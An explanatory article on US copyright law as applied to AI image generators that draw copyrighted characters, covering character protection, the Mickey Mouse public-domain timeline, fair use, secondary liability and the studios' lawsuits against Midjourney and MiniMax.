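# Who is liable when AI image tools produce copyrighted characters

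## What copyright protects in a cartoon character, and how image generators come to draw one

An image generator is software that makes pictures, and often short videos, from a written request or an uploaded image. If a user enters a prompt such as "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX", the output is a sharp picture of Yoda, a character whose copyright belongs to Disney. The user might be liable to Disney for that picture, and so might the vendor, the company that builds the generator or offers it to users. In the United States, liability depends on several copyright doctrines that judges developed in cases about dance halls, video recorders and file-sharing programs. The big studios have sued two vendors of image and video generators, and neither case has reached trial.

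Before any of those doctrines matters, the studio has to own something that the picture copies.

### When the character itself has copyright

Copying a frame of *Star Wars* without permission clearly risks infringing the film's copyright. Image generators, however, rarely reproduce a frame and more often put a character in a new scene, such as Darth Vader pushing a trolley round a supermarket. Disney has a claim over that picture only if the law protects Darth Vader separately from the films in which he appears.

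American courts give that protection to some characters and refuse it to others. The leading test comes from *DC Comics v. Towle*, a 2015 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind trial courts in California, where the studios brought their suits. Mark Towle built and sold full-size replicas of the Batmobile for about $90,000 each. DC Comics argued that the car was a character in its own right, and the court agreed, using a test with three parts:

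1. The character must generally have physical as well as conceptual qualities. A name alone, or a personality that nobody has ever drawn, is weak ground.
2. It must be "sufficiently delineated" to be recognisable as the same character whenever it appears. Its traits have to stay consistent, though its exact look may change.
3. It must be "especially distinctive" and contain some unique elements of expression.

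The Batmobile passed even though its designers had restyled it many times, because it was always Batman's gadget-filled, bat-themed crime-fighting car. A magician in an ordinary magician's outfit or a generic muscular superhero in a cape would fail the third part.

The studios' lawyers clearly wrote to meet this test. Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), filed against the vendor Midjourney, describes characters from one franchise after another as having "expressive conceptual and physical qualities", and lists those qualities. The Minions have a capsule-shaped body, yellow colour, one or two brown eyes, no visible nose or ears, black gloves, metal goggles and, often, denim overalls. A court is unlikely to find that a Minion fails the test. According to *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax*, a case summary by the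 law firm Loeb & Loeb, the judge in the parallel suit against the Chinese vendor MiniMax cited *Towle* and accepted that dozens of the studios' characters qualify. That ruling came at the pleading stage, when a court assumes the alleged facts are true.

In Disney, Universal and Midjourney's *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a planning document that both sides file early in a case, Midjourney instead questions whether each copyright registration covers the character named, whether the studios can trace their ownership of the older works, and whether earlier owners met the formalities that once applied, such as printing a copyright notice and renewing on time. These challenges must be resolved slowly, document by document. They could remove individual works from the case, but they are unlikely to defeat the claim over Spider-Man.

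Besides owning the character, the studio must show that the output copies the character's protected expression. Outputs are seldom exact duplicates, so the question becomes whether the two are "substantially similar". Courts in the Ninth Circuit first compare specific features, leaving out whatever copyright does not cover, such as ideas, stock elements and anything whose copyright has expired. A jury then decides whether an ordinary viewer would find the overall concept and feel of the two substantially similar. Copyright does not protect the idea of a small yellow cartoon creature, but it does protect Universal's expression of that idea as a yellow capsule with strapped-on goggles, overalls and a few black hairs. A picture can copy that expression without matching any single frame.

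Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* points out that plaintiffs may have to litigate each alleged infringement separately because outputs vary from the originals. It also quotes a lawyer, Randall McCarthy, who argues that an output may be only a draft, since users often alter it afterward. Similarity looks easy to prove for the near-perfect Yodas and Shreks that the studios chose as exhibits, but it is harder to prove for a loose sketch of a green ogre.

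### Mickey Mouse, one year at a time

Copyright also expires, and Mickey Mouse is the best-known character whose copyright has begun to expire. Disney released *Steamboat Willie* in 1928. Copyright in American works of that period lasts until the end of the 95th calendar year after publication, if the owner kept up the formalities, so the film and the version of Mickey in it became free for anyone to copy on 1 January 2024. Another year's cartoons have become free to copy each New Year's Day since then.

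| Free in the US from | Works published in | What they add to the character |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | 1928 | The original black-and-white mouse: round ears, thin limbs, long tail, buttoned shorts, big shoes |
| 1 January 2025 | 1929 | White gloves; Mickey's first spoken words |
| 1 January 2026 | 1930 | That year's cartoons and the first newspaper strips, plus the dog Disney later named Pluto |
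| 1 January 2027 | 1931 | That year's cartoons |
| 1 January 2031 | 1935 | *The Band Concert*, the first Mickey cartoon released in colour |
| 1 January 2036 | 1940 | The sorcerer's robe and hat of *Fantasia* |

As of December 2026, anyone in the United States may draw, sell or generate a Mickey Mouse with any feature that Disney had published by the end of 1930, including the gloves and the ability to talk. Disney still holds the copyright in the softer face of the late 1930s, with pupils in the eyes, and in the *Fantasia* costume.

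The copyright in a later version of a character covers only what that version added. A federal appeals court applied this rule to Sherlock Holmes in 2014, when some of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories were in the public domain and others were still under copyright. Writers could use Holmes as he appeared in the public domain stories, but not what the protected stories added. An addition must also be original enough to be protected. It is arguable whether coloring Mickey's shorts red is original enough, but his redrawn face almost certainly is.

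Trademark is a separate right that protects signs identifying who made a product, and it lasts as long as the owner keeps using the sign. Disney uses Mickey as such a sign, and its animation studio's logo includes a clip of the 1928 version. Someone who puts *Steamboat Willie* on a lunchbox in a way that leads shoppers to think Disney made it can still lose a trademark case. But the Supreme Court has refused to let trademark law create a copyright that never expires (*Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox*, 2003), so a clearly labelled picture of the 1928 Mickey should be safe.

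Most of the characters in the lawsuits will stay under copyright for decades. By the same calculation, Spider-Man as first published in 1962 becomes free to use in 2058, the Darth Vader of the 1977 film in 2073, and Shrek in 2097. Even with Mickey, a user who types only "Mickey Mouse" may want the free version but get the modern one, because most pictures of Mickey on the internet show the modern version and a generator's output tends to resemble the pictures it was trained on.

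### How the character gets into the generator

Midjourney's generator is a diffusion model. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* explains that developers add random noise to a picture until it is almost unrecognisable, and the program learns to remove it. To train the model, the developer first gathers a huge number of captioned pictures; Midjourney says it collected billions from the internet. Software adds a known amount of noise to one picture and passes it, with its caption, to the model, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers. The model estimates the noise. The software compares that estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the numbers so that the next estimate will be slightly better. It repeats this process across the whole collection.

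To generate a picture, the software works in the opposite direction, starting with pure noise. The model estimates which part of the noise to remove, using the user's prompt in place of the caption. The software removes a little and repeats these steps dozens of times until a picture remains.

An image generator can learn to draw a Minion without anyone programming it in. The estimates improve when the numbers capture what pictures with similar captions have in common, and thousands of pictures captioned "Minion" have nearly everything in common because Universal draws the character consistently. The same consistency that earns a character its own copyright under *Towle* also makes it easy for a generator to reproduce.

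An image generator can produce a character even when the prompt doesn't name it. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, and Reid Southen, a film artist, showed this with Midjourney in a January 2024 article on which Disney and Universal rely heavily. Their prompt "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls" produced Minions, and "protocol droid from classic sci-fi movie" produced C-3PO alongside R2-D2. The single word "screencap", which describes a type of picture but no subject, produced Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa from *Frozen*. This is probably because so many of the captioned screen captures online come from a few very popular films.

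Outputs also tend to contain far more detail than the user's prompt. If someone types only "yoda", the ears, wrinkles and robe all come from the trained model. The studios emphasize this because it bears on who made the copy.

Disney and Universal allege that the model contains stored copies of their works, while Midjourney says in the joint report that training teaches the model concepts and how language relates to images. Neither description is complete. A trained model is far too small to hold billions of pictures, yet Marcus and Southen got Midjourney to return close copies of stills from *Avengers: Infinity War*, which is hard to explain if the model learned only concepts. Whether a vendor may lawfully train on such pictures is a separate question. By July 2026, two of the first three US trial-court rulings on it had favored the AI company and one had gone against it, according to Clifford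 Chance's *AI and copyright* (2026).

Where the trained model runs matters more for liability than how it works. Midjourney hosts its generator on its own computers, so it handles every prompt and output. According to Disney and Universal, subscribers pay between $10 and $120 a month, and a picture takes about a minute of processor time, so the cheapest plan's 3.3 hours are enough for roughly 200 pictures. Midjourney already refuses some prompts that ask for nudity or violence. It also shows subscribers' outputs, with the prompts behind them, on a public gallery called Explore.

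A downloadable model is a file that users run on their own machines. Stability AI released the best-known early one, Stable Diffusion, in 2022. Once a user has the file, the vendor cannot see the prompts, refuse them or withdraw the model, and it earns nothing from any particular picture. Users can also train the model further on a few dozen pictures of one character and share the result. Almost every argument about a vendor's knowledge, control or profit therefore leads to a different conclusion for a downloadable model than for one the vendor runs itself.

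### Three routes to the vendor, and what a win is worth

A studio can try to reach the vendor by three routes:

- Direct infringement: the vendor itself did something that the law reserves to the copyright owner, such as copying or displaying the character, and the vendor's own conduct caused the copy.
- Contributory infringement: users did the infringing and the vendor intended them to, which a studio can prove by showing that the vendor actively encouraged it (inducement) or sold a service with no substantial lawful use (a service tailored to infringement).
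- Vicarious liability: users did the infringing, and the vendor could control it and profited directly from it.

The studio can then claim either its actual losses and the infringer's profits, or statutory damages, which need no proof of loss. Under the Copyright Act, statutory damages range from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed. They can rise to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful, or fall to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know the use was infringing.

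The range of statutory damages depends on the number of works infringed, not the number of pictures made. If a vendor wilfully infringes one Shrek film, a court can award at most $150,000, whether the vendor's service made one picture or a million. For 100 infringed films, the maximum is $15 million (100 × $150,000), and the minimum in an ordinary case is $75,000 (100 × $750). The number of pictures can still affect the award, because a court considers the extent of the infringement when choosing a figure within the range.

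The main dispute is therefore over how many works were infringed, and characters make that harder to count. Disney and Universal attached lists of registered works to their complaint, and Simba is listed under at least seven titles, including two film sequels and three episodes of a television series. One picture of Simba could count as infringing seven works, for a maximum of $1.05 million, or one work, for a maximum of $150,000. Both sides would have an argument, because the Act treats all the parts of a derivative work as one work, while courts have often counted television episodes separately.

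By the same arithmetic, the very large sums in AI copyright cases have come from other kinds of dispute. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, which the law firm McKool Smith calculates as about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. A studio with a few hundred titles cannot win nearly that much in statutory damages. Midjourney reportedly took in $300 million in 2024, so $15 million would be about five per cent of a year's revenue. The studios' demand for a court order controlling how the service operates is probably a bigger threat to Midjourney.

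### The suits against Midjourney and MiniMax

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney on 11 June 2025 in the federal court for the Central District of California. The plaintiffs are seven companies in the two groups, including Marvel, Lucasfilm and DreamWorks Animation. Both studios had written to Midjourney to demand that it stop. They say Midjourney told Disney in December 2024 that it was reviewing the letter, then stopped responding, and never answered Universal.

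Most of the studios' complaint consists of pictures. Many pages show a prompt and Midjourney's output next to the studio's own image of a character, such as Bart Simpson on a skateboard, Buzz Lightyear in flight, Chewbacca, Groot or the Boss Baby. Many others show the results of searching the Explore gallery for a character's name. The studios plead direct infringement first, for both the training and the outputs. They plead contributory and vicarious liability as a fallback, in case Midjourney argues that its subscribers made the pictures. They want a jury trial, damages of up to $150,000 per work or Midjourney's profits, and an injunction that would, among other things, bar Midjourney from offering its image or video service without "appropriate copyright protection measures".

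Midjourney blames its subscribers, arguing in the joint report that users prompt the tool. It says that the vast majority of more than a billion user images have nothing to do with the studios, and that many of those showing famous characters are commentary or harmless fan art. It adds that the studios never used its procedure for taking down specific images. Midjourney also pleads fair use, the defence that excuses some unlicensed copying, and "unclean hands". The law firm Sterne Kessler summarises the second defence as a claim that the studios have themselves used and benefited from Midjourney and trained AI models on copyrighted material.

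Warner Bros. also sued Midjourney on 4 September 2025, with DC Comics, Hanna-Barbera, the Cartoon Network and Turner Entertainment, adding Superman and Bugs Bunny to the dispute. The claims and lawyers are the same as in the earlier case. Midjourney answered on 7 October, and on 4 November Judge John Kronstadt consolidated the two cases for all purposes, including trial, according to the docket on PacerMonitor.

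In 2026 the two sides fought mainly over evidence. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their own use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests. On 29 September another order required Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the images and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, and required a named person to swear that nothing is missing, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). If the training collection contains many Disney stills, the studios will no longer have to infer the copying from the outputs.

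In July 2026, Midjourney asked Judge Kronstadt to reject the contributory claim on the written pleadings alone, relying on the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment*, 2026). The studios replied that their complaints are full of allegations of intent and that the motion does not address vicarious liability (MLex, *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney*, 2026). Midjourney answered that nothing alleged amounts to clear and affirmative encouragement (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026). PayAuthors still listed the motion as undecided in mid-October 2026. In October 2025, the studios had proposed 21 December 2026 as the last day for filing motions and Midjourney had proposed 29 March 2027, so a decision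 on the merits before 2027 is very unlikely.

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. jointly sued a Shanghai company and a Singapore company that trade as MiniMax on 16 September 2025, also in California. MiniMax's product, Hailuo AI, makes images and short videos from prompts and was marketed as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". The studios' examples include videos their own lawyers generated and MiniMax's advertisements, which Loeb & Loeb report featured the studios' superheroes on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram. The claims match those against Midjourney, and the studios again want damages and an injunction. The judge refused to dismiss the case in May 2026, according to Law360's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. et al v. Minimax et al* (2025), so the studios can now gather evidence.

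### Five example cases

The pictures in these suits fall into a few types, and the doctrines treat them differently. Five cases cover most of the ground. In each one the generator is a hosted service, unless the text says otherwise, and the character is still in copyright. (Had the user asked for the Mickey of 1928 and got it, there would be no copyright claim to argue about.)

1. The named character. A user types "Darth Vader walking around the Death Star with a red lightsaber" and gets exactly that. Most of the examples in the Midjourney complaint are of this kind.
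2. The described character. A user types "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls" and gets a Minion. Perhaps the user wanted a Minion and was avoiding the word, or perhaps the user had never seen one. The prompt looks the same either way.
3. The unasked character. A user types "superhero fight scene", which names and describes nobody in particular, and Spider-Man turns up in the output. Disney and Universal got this result from Midjourney.
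4. The uploaded character. A user uploads a picture of Shrek and asks the generator to change the pose or make it move. Here the user brings the character to the generator, and the output might look like Shrek even if no picture of him had been in the training collection. Midjourney's "animate" button, which turns a still it has already generated into a video, is a near relative.
5. The parody. A user asks for the modern Mickey Mouse as a debt collector, demanding royalties from a nursery school that has painted him on its wall, in order to mock Disney's reputation for guarding its copyrights. The prompt names the character just as in the Darth Vader case, and the output may be every bit as accurate. Only the user's purpose is different, and the vendor's computers have no reliable way of reading that from the prompt.

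## Whether the user who asks for the character infringes

Contributory and vicarious claims both fail if no user has infringed. If Midjourney's subscribers may lawfully make pictures of Darth Vader, Midjourney cannot be secondarily liable for helping them, however much it encouraged them or earned from them. Judge Eumi Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California cited earlier decisions for this rule, covering both kinds of claim, in her *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025). Music publishers had brought that suit over song lyrics produced by Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. If no user has infringed, a studio must show that the vendor itself made the copy.

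As of March 2026, no court had directly decided whether someone who prompts a generator is liable for the output, according to the National Law Review's *Could End Users of Generative AI Systems Face Copyright Infringement Liability* (2026), so the answer has to come from older cases about photocopies, home taping and fan films.

### What the user does with the picture

The Copyright Act reserves to the owner the rights to reproduce a work, adapt it, distribute copies to the public, and display or perform it in public. Generating a picture of Vader in a supermarket produces a copy of the character and probably an adaptation too. The Act does not reserve mere possession, so keeping the picture is not a further reserved act, but every further download makes another copy. Posting the picture is a public display (or a public performance, if it is a video), and selling it on a mug is distribution.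 Because generating the picture is already a reserved act, the user needs an excuse for it even if nobody else ever sees the result.

Some users also publish their images without meaning to. Midjourney's terms make prompts and outputs public by default, according to the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026).

Good faith can reduce the damages a user owes, but it doesn't excuse the infringement. Direct infringement is a strict liability wrong, so the owner need not prove that the copier knew or intended anything. In 1976, George Harrison lost a case over a tune that the judge accepted he had copied subconsciously. Copying at second hand doesn't protect the user either, because the Ninth Circuit has held that someone who copies from a copy can be liable to the original owner.

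The user must still be the one who did the copying, and the National Law Review suggests a possible defense on this point. The US Copyright Office compares a person who prompts a generator to someone who hires an artist and gives general instructions, so it usually denies the person a copyright in the result. If users have too little control to be authors, they may also have too little control to be infringers. This argument is weak for a user who typed "Darth Vader", because a person can copy without contributing anything creative. Someone who photocopies a page gains no copyright but has plainly copied the page. The argument is much stronger for a user who typed "superhero fight scene" and got Spider-Man, since nothing that user did picked out the character.

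### Fair use and the purpose of the picture

The usual excuse is fair use, and the person relying on it has to prove it. A court weighs four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial.
2. The nature of the original work. Fiction gets more protection than fact.
3. How much of the original the user took, and how important that part was.
4. The effect on the market for the original, including the market for licences.

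The second fair use factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, favours the studio whenever the work is a cartoon or a film. The third, the amount copied, usually does too, because a recognisable image of Yoda includes most of his distinctive features. Most of the argument is therefore about the purpose of the use and its effect on the market.

The leading case on purpose is *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981, and Andy Warhol later based a series of silkscreen portraits on the photograph. After Prince died, Warhol's foundation licensed one of them to a magazine publisher for $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing. The Supreme Court held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith. Warhol had changed the look of the photograph, but the foundation was licensing a portrait of Prince to illustrate a magazine about him, and Goldsmith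 licensed her photographs of Prince for the same purpose. The Court ruled only on that licence, not on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the portraits. Whether a picture is fair use can therefore depend on how it is used.

Lawyers disagree about how much *Warhol* changed. The music publishers call it a "sea change". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supports Anthropic in the case, replies in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) that the Court expressly reaffirmed its older decisions, under which a use is transformative if it adds something new and important. The disagreement probably matters little for most pictures of famous characters. A picture of Vader pushing a trolley is new, but people look at it for much the same reason they look at Disney's own pictures of him.

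A fair use defense will almost certainly fail for a seller who prints a generated Minion on T-shirts. The use is commercial and has the same purpose as Universal's licensed shirts, and each sale may replace the sale of a licensed shirt.

Parody is the user's strongest defense. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), over a rap version of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court held that even a commercial parody can be fair use, because a parody has to borrow from its target to mock it. The joke must be at least partly about the original. The publisher of a book that retold the O.J. Simpson murder trial in the manner of *The Cat in the Hat* lost in the Ninth Circuit in 1997 because the book used Dr. Seuss's style to make fun of something else.

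In 1978 the Ninth Circuit ruled against the *Air Pirates* comics, which showed Mickey Mouse and other Disney characters taking drugs and having sex, because the cartoonists had copied the drawings more closely than the parody required. *Campbell* has since given parodists more freedom, but image generators tend to return an exact likeness whether or not the parody needs one.

It is less clear whether private fan art infringes. The closest precedent is the Supreme Court's 1984 decision that people could tape television programmes at home to watch later. The Court relied on the taping being private and non-commercial, and on the lack of proven harm. A Vader picture that stays on someone's laptop seems similar, but the broadcasters had offered those programmes free to the same viewers, whereas the studios allege that Midjourney competes with companies that have negotiated for licences to the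 studios' characters. If people will pay for a licensed generator that draws Vader, an unlicensed picture could cost Disney a sale even if nobody else sees it.

Posting the picture weakens a fair use defence. In 2017 a judge of the court now hearing the Midjourney cases rejected fair use for *Axanar*, a *Star Trek* fan film that had raised more than $1 million from supporters, even though its makers had released a short prequel free on YouTube. A single picture on a personal page is very different from a crowdfunded film, and studios seldom pursue such pictures, but their tolerance isn't permission. In a June 2026 order in the Midjourney case, the magistrate judge accepted that industry custom may have some relevance to fair use but noted that courts consistently reject "everybody else is doing it" as a defence.

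An art director who generates ten ogres while brainstorming, one of which is Shrek, may infringe even without using any of them. In a 1986 case that Disney brought over an unfinished *Pinocchio* film, a California federal court held that storyboards and other preparatory work could infringe by themselves. Randall McCarthy, the lawyer who calls an output only a draft, therefore overstated the law when he told Bloomberg Government that nobody is guilty of infringement "before you're done painting". The art director still has a fair use argument, and a decent one if the Shrek image never leaves the office, because it is hard to see what Universal has lost.

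### Midjourney's lawful users

Midjourney's defence depends on this variety of uses. In its answer to the complaint, Midjourney (2025) lists fan art, commentary and "experimentation and ideation" as legitimate reasons to depict the studios' characters. It argues that it cannot know whether an image infringes unless the owner identifies it and explains how someone is using it, and notes that its terms forbid users to infringe. It also says that many dozens of its subscribers are associated with the studios' corporate email addresses, and an animator who draws Elsa for Disney presumably has Disney's permission.

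EFF makes a broader case for the users, citing examples such as a portrait of the novelist Octavia Butler shown at San Francisco's airport and Alex Smith's queer, plus-sized Black superheroes. These examples are good evidence that image generators have creative and lawful uses, but they do little to show that pictures of Superman are lawful, because Smith's superheroes are different characters.

The studios describe Midjourney as a virtual vending machine for unauthorised copies. On that view, the customer's plans for the copy do not matter, because Midjourney has sold it before the customer uses it. They add that since Midjourney can block nudity and gore, it could also block their characters.

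Whether users' purposes matter depends on which claim the studio brings. When a studio sues the vendor as a direct infringer, the court looks at the vendor's own purpose. In 1996 a federal appeals court refused to let a copy shop that sold course packs rely on its student customers' educational purposes. When the studio sues the vendor for its users' infringement, the users' purposes matter because a user whose use is fair has not infringed.

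Even then, a studio needs only one infringing user for each film to satisfy this element, however many other users act lawfully, because statutory damages depend on the number of works. The magistrate judge put the number of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' works at tens of millions, and at least one of the resulting pictures has almost certainly ended up on a T-shirt. The share of lawful uses matters far more in deciding what Midjourney intended and how broad an injunction should be.

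### Pictures that the studio's own lawyers asked for

The studio still has to prove that somebody infringed, and the simplest way to get examples is for its lawyers to open an account and type "Spider-Man". According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney’s copyright claims*, MiniMax's Singapore company objected that the studios relied mainly on 52 videos their lawyers had made with Hailuo AI. Quoting a 1965 Ninth Circuit decision, it argued that "a copyright owner cannot infringe its own copyright".

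The objection is right that a lawyer who prompts on Disney's behalf has Disney's permission and so cannot be the infringing user whom a secondary claim needs. But if the vendor is the one that makes the copy, the lawyer's request works like a test purchase. In 1994 the Eighth Circuit held a photo shop liable for copying portraits at the request of the copyright owner's investigator, and rejected the shop's argument that the owner had thereby authorised the copies. The resulting picture is also evidence of what the generator gives other users who type the same words.

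The copyright lawyer Aaron Moss, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, points to other evidence the studios had against MiniMax: subscribers' Instagram videos of Spider-Man and the Simpsons, and posts on Reddit, TikTok and YouTube. Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that both the direct and the secondary claims survived MiniMax's attempt to have the case dismissed.

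Two judges had already reached different results on this kind of evidence in the spring of 2025. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, Judge Lee dismissed the music publishers' contributory and vicarious infringement claims on 26 March. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* explains that the publishers had alleged only that unidentified users "might" ask Claude for lyrics, and that they appeared to concede at the hearing that they or their investigators had written at least some of the example prompts. Lee left open whether an investigator's prompt could count as a third party's infringement.

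Nine days later, in New York, Judge Sidney Stein allowed contributory infringement claims by the *New York Times* and other newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft to proceed. OpenAI had accused the *Times* of paying someone to exploit a bug with deceptive prompts; the *Times* said it had only typed in the opening words of its own articles. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive*, Stein held that the newspapers' many examples, including more than 100 pages from the *Times* alone, made infringement by users plausible when combined with "widely publicized" instances of it. The two rulings are fairly easy to reconcile because the newspapers, unlike the publishers, had pointed to real users.

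Stein went further in December 2025, in a suit by the publisher Ziff Davis. OpenAI argued that only Ziff Davis's own lawyers or experts had obtained the copied articles. In *Opinion & Order*, Stein (2025) replied that if ChatGPT produced them for Ziff Davis, it was plausible that it had produced them for others. Stein was discussing a claim about the removal of copyright notices, but the same reasoning applies here. However, plausibility is enough only at the pleading stage, and a jury would need much more.

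Both cases now involve real users' records. The music publishers amended their complaint to allege that Anthropic had collected prompts and outputs containing their lyrics, and that it was notified whenever a user's request set off its filters. Anthropic denied this, but Lee had to assume it was true and reinstated the claims in October 2025. By March 2026 the publishers were citing Anthropic's own records of Claude giving lyrics to users, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Infringement on a massive scale*. That month a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

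Neither case has settled whether users infringe. After the Supreme Court narrowed contributory infringement in *Cox v. Sony*, the newspapers dropped their claim that OpenAI had materially contributed to users' infringement, and Stein dismissed it for good in August 2026 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026)). That change concerned the vendor's role and did not affect Stein's reasoning about users.

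Lee said at a hearing in October 2026 that "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At another hearing that month, Lee complained that no one had clearly answered which categories of output were in dispute (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). The same publishers have a second suit over more than 20,000 songs. Anthropic objected that the complaint in that suit "lacks even a single example" of an infringing output (Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers’ $3B lyrics suit* (2026)). In November, Lee dismissed claims in the second suit but allowed the publishers to amend (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

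Disney and Universal are better placed than the music publishers were, because the Explore gallery gives them pictures that real subscribers made. Midjourney still says that the studios or their agents created some of the images in the complaint. It asked for every prompt the studios had tried, including those that produced nothing useful. The magistrate judge refused in the June 2026 order, treating the unused prompts as lawyers' confidential preparation for the case. Tushnet objects that the ruling makes it harder to learn how much effort an infringing output takes. The number of attempts does matter, but a fair sample of subscribers' own prompts would better show what ordinary users get, and the two sides were finalising a method for drawing one.

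### The five cases, sorted

The answer for each example depends on what the user does after the picture appears.

| Case | The user keeps it private | The user posts or sells it |
|---|---|---|
| Named character (Darth Vader) | Uncertain | Likely infringing |
| Described character (a Minion) | Uncertain | Likely infringing |
| Unasked character (Spider-Man) | Likely lawful | Likely infringing |
| Uploaded character (Shrek) | Uncertain | Likely infringing |
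| Parody (Mickey as debt collector) | Likely lawful | Likely lawful, though less surely on merchandise |

Whether the three private pictures marked uncertain infringe depends on whether fair use covers private fan art. Of those users, the one who uploads Shrek would find it hardest to deny copying, because they supplied the picture. The user who describes a Minion without ever having seen one is more sympathetic, but once the picture is on sale, that affects only the damages. The debt-collecting Mickey has a stronger fair use defense than a Mickey who merely comments on the news, because it is a joke about Disney's own conduct.

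The hardest case for the studios is when the tool produces Spider-Man for a user who didn't ask for him. If the user glances at the picture and closes the window, the generator has still produced a copy of Spider-Man, but the user probably hasn't infringed. Without an infringing user, the vendor can't be contributorily or vicariously liable, so Disney can recover for that picture only by showing that the vendor made it.

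## Whether the vendor itself makes the copy

The vendor of a hosted service physically makes every picture. When the prompt "superhero fight scene" produces Spider-Man, Midjourney's software draws him on computers that Midjourney runs. American courts do not treat that as enough to hold a company liable for direct infringement, because automatic systems make nearly every copy on the internet. They also require volitional conduct, meaning that the company's own conduct, and not merely its equipment, must have caused the copy.

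The word "volitional" is misleading, because direct infringement is still a strict liability wrong and the studio need not prove intent. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) describes the volitional conduct requirement as a way of sorting defendants into direct and indirect infringers, not excusing them. If only the user made the copy, the studio has to prove secondary liability, which is harder. This sorting works well when the user is an infringer, but there may be no infringing user when the tool produces Spider-Man for someone who didn't ask for him.

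### Newsgroups, photographs and television

The requirement comes from a 1995 case about Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. A critic of Scientology posted some of the church's texts to one of the groups. Computers at Netcom, an internet provider, automatically copied the message, stored it for eleven days and passed it on to other computers. The owner of the texts sued Netcom for direct infringement. A federal judge in California ruled for Netcom on that claim because direct infringement needs "some element of volition or causation", which is missing when a user starts the copying and the company's system merely carries it out.

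The judge had a practical reason to say so, because two years earlier the Ninth Circuit had held that loading a program into a computer's working memory makes a copy. Combined with strict liability, that holding would have made every company whose machines handled an infringing message an infringer. *A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Aleksander Goranin, 2025) explains the doctrine as a response to the harshness of that rule.

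*CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004) took the idea further. LoopNet ran a website on which users advertised commercial property. Before a user's photograph appeared, a LoopNet employee looked at it and clicked to accept or reject it. Some of the photographs belonged to a competitor, CoStar. The Fourth Circuit held that the users had copied them and LoopNet had not, despite the employee's review. The majority reasoned that the user had begun the process and that LoopNet's check reduced infringement. One judge dissented, objecting that the ruling gave online businesses far more protection than print publishers get.

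*Cartoon Network v. CSC* (2008) concerned a service from the cable company Cablevision that let customers record programmes with a remote control and stored the recordings on Cablevision's servers instead of in a box at home. Cablevision built the system, ran it and chose the channels. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, still held that the customer made each recording, as with a home recorder, where the maker is the person "who actually presses the button". It compared Cablevision to a shop that charges customers to use its photocopier. The court distinguished asking an employee to make a copy from giving a command to a machine that automatically obeys. But it left open whether a company might contribute so much to a copy that it should be directly liable even though someone else had made it.

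The Ninth Circuit followed that decision in a 2014 case about the satellite company Dish. Once a subscriber switched on a feature, Dish's recorder saved the four big networks' whole prime-time schedule every night. Dish had picked the networks and the hours, but the court thought the subscriber, not Dish, had probably made the copies. This is a problem for the studios because Ninth Circuit decisions bind the judge in the Midjourney case.

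The Supreme Court could have settled the matter in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014) but did not. Aereo kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse. When a subscriber chose a broadcast, the system assigned that person an antenna, made a personal copy and streamed it a few seconds behind the live programme. Six of the nine justices held that Aereo itself was publicly performing the programmes, mainly because it closely resembled the cable companies that Congress had amended the Copyright Act to cover. They did not mention volition, but they said that a user's part in selecting content might matter for other technologies.

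Justice Antonin Scalia dissented and would have cleared Aereo of direct infringement, but his reasoning helps the studios. He accepted that a copy shop doesn't infringe when a customer brings in a book and copies it. A video-on-demand service such as Netflix also responds automatically to its customers, but it would be directly liable for unlicensed films because it chooses which films to offer. Aereo relayed whatever the broadcasters aired, so Scalia likened it to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card.

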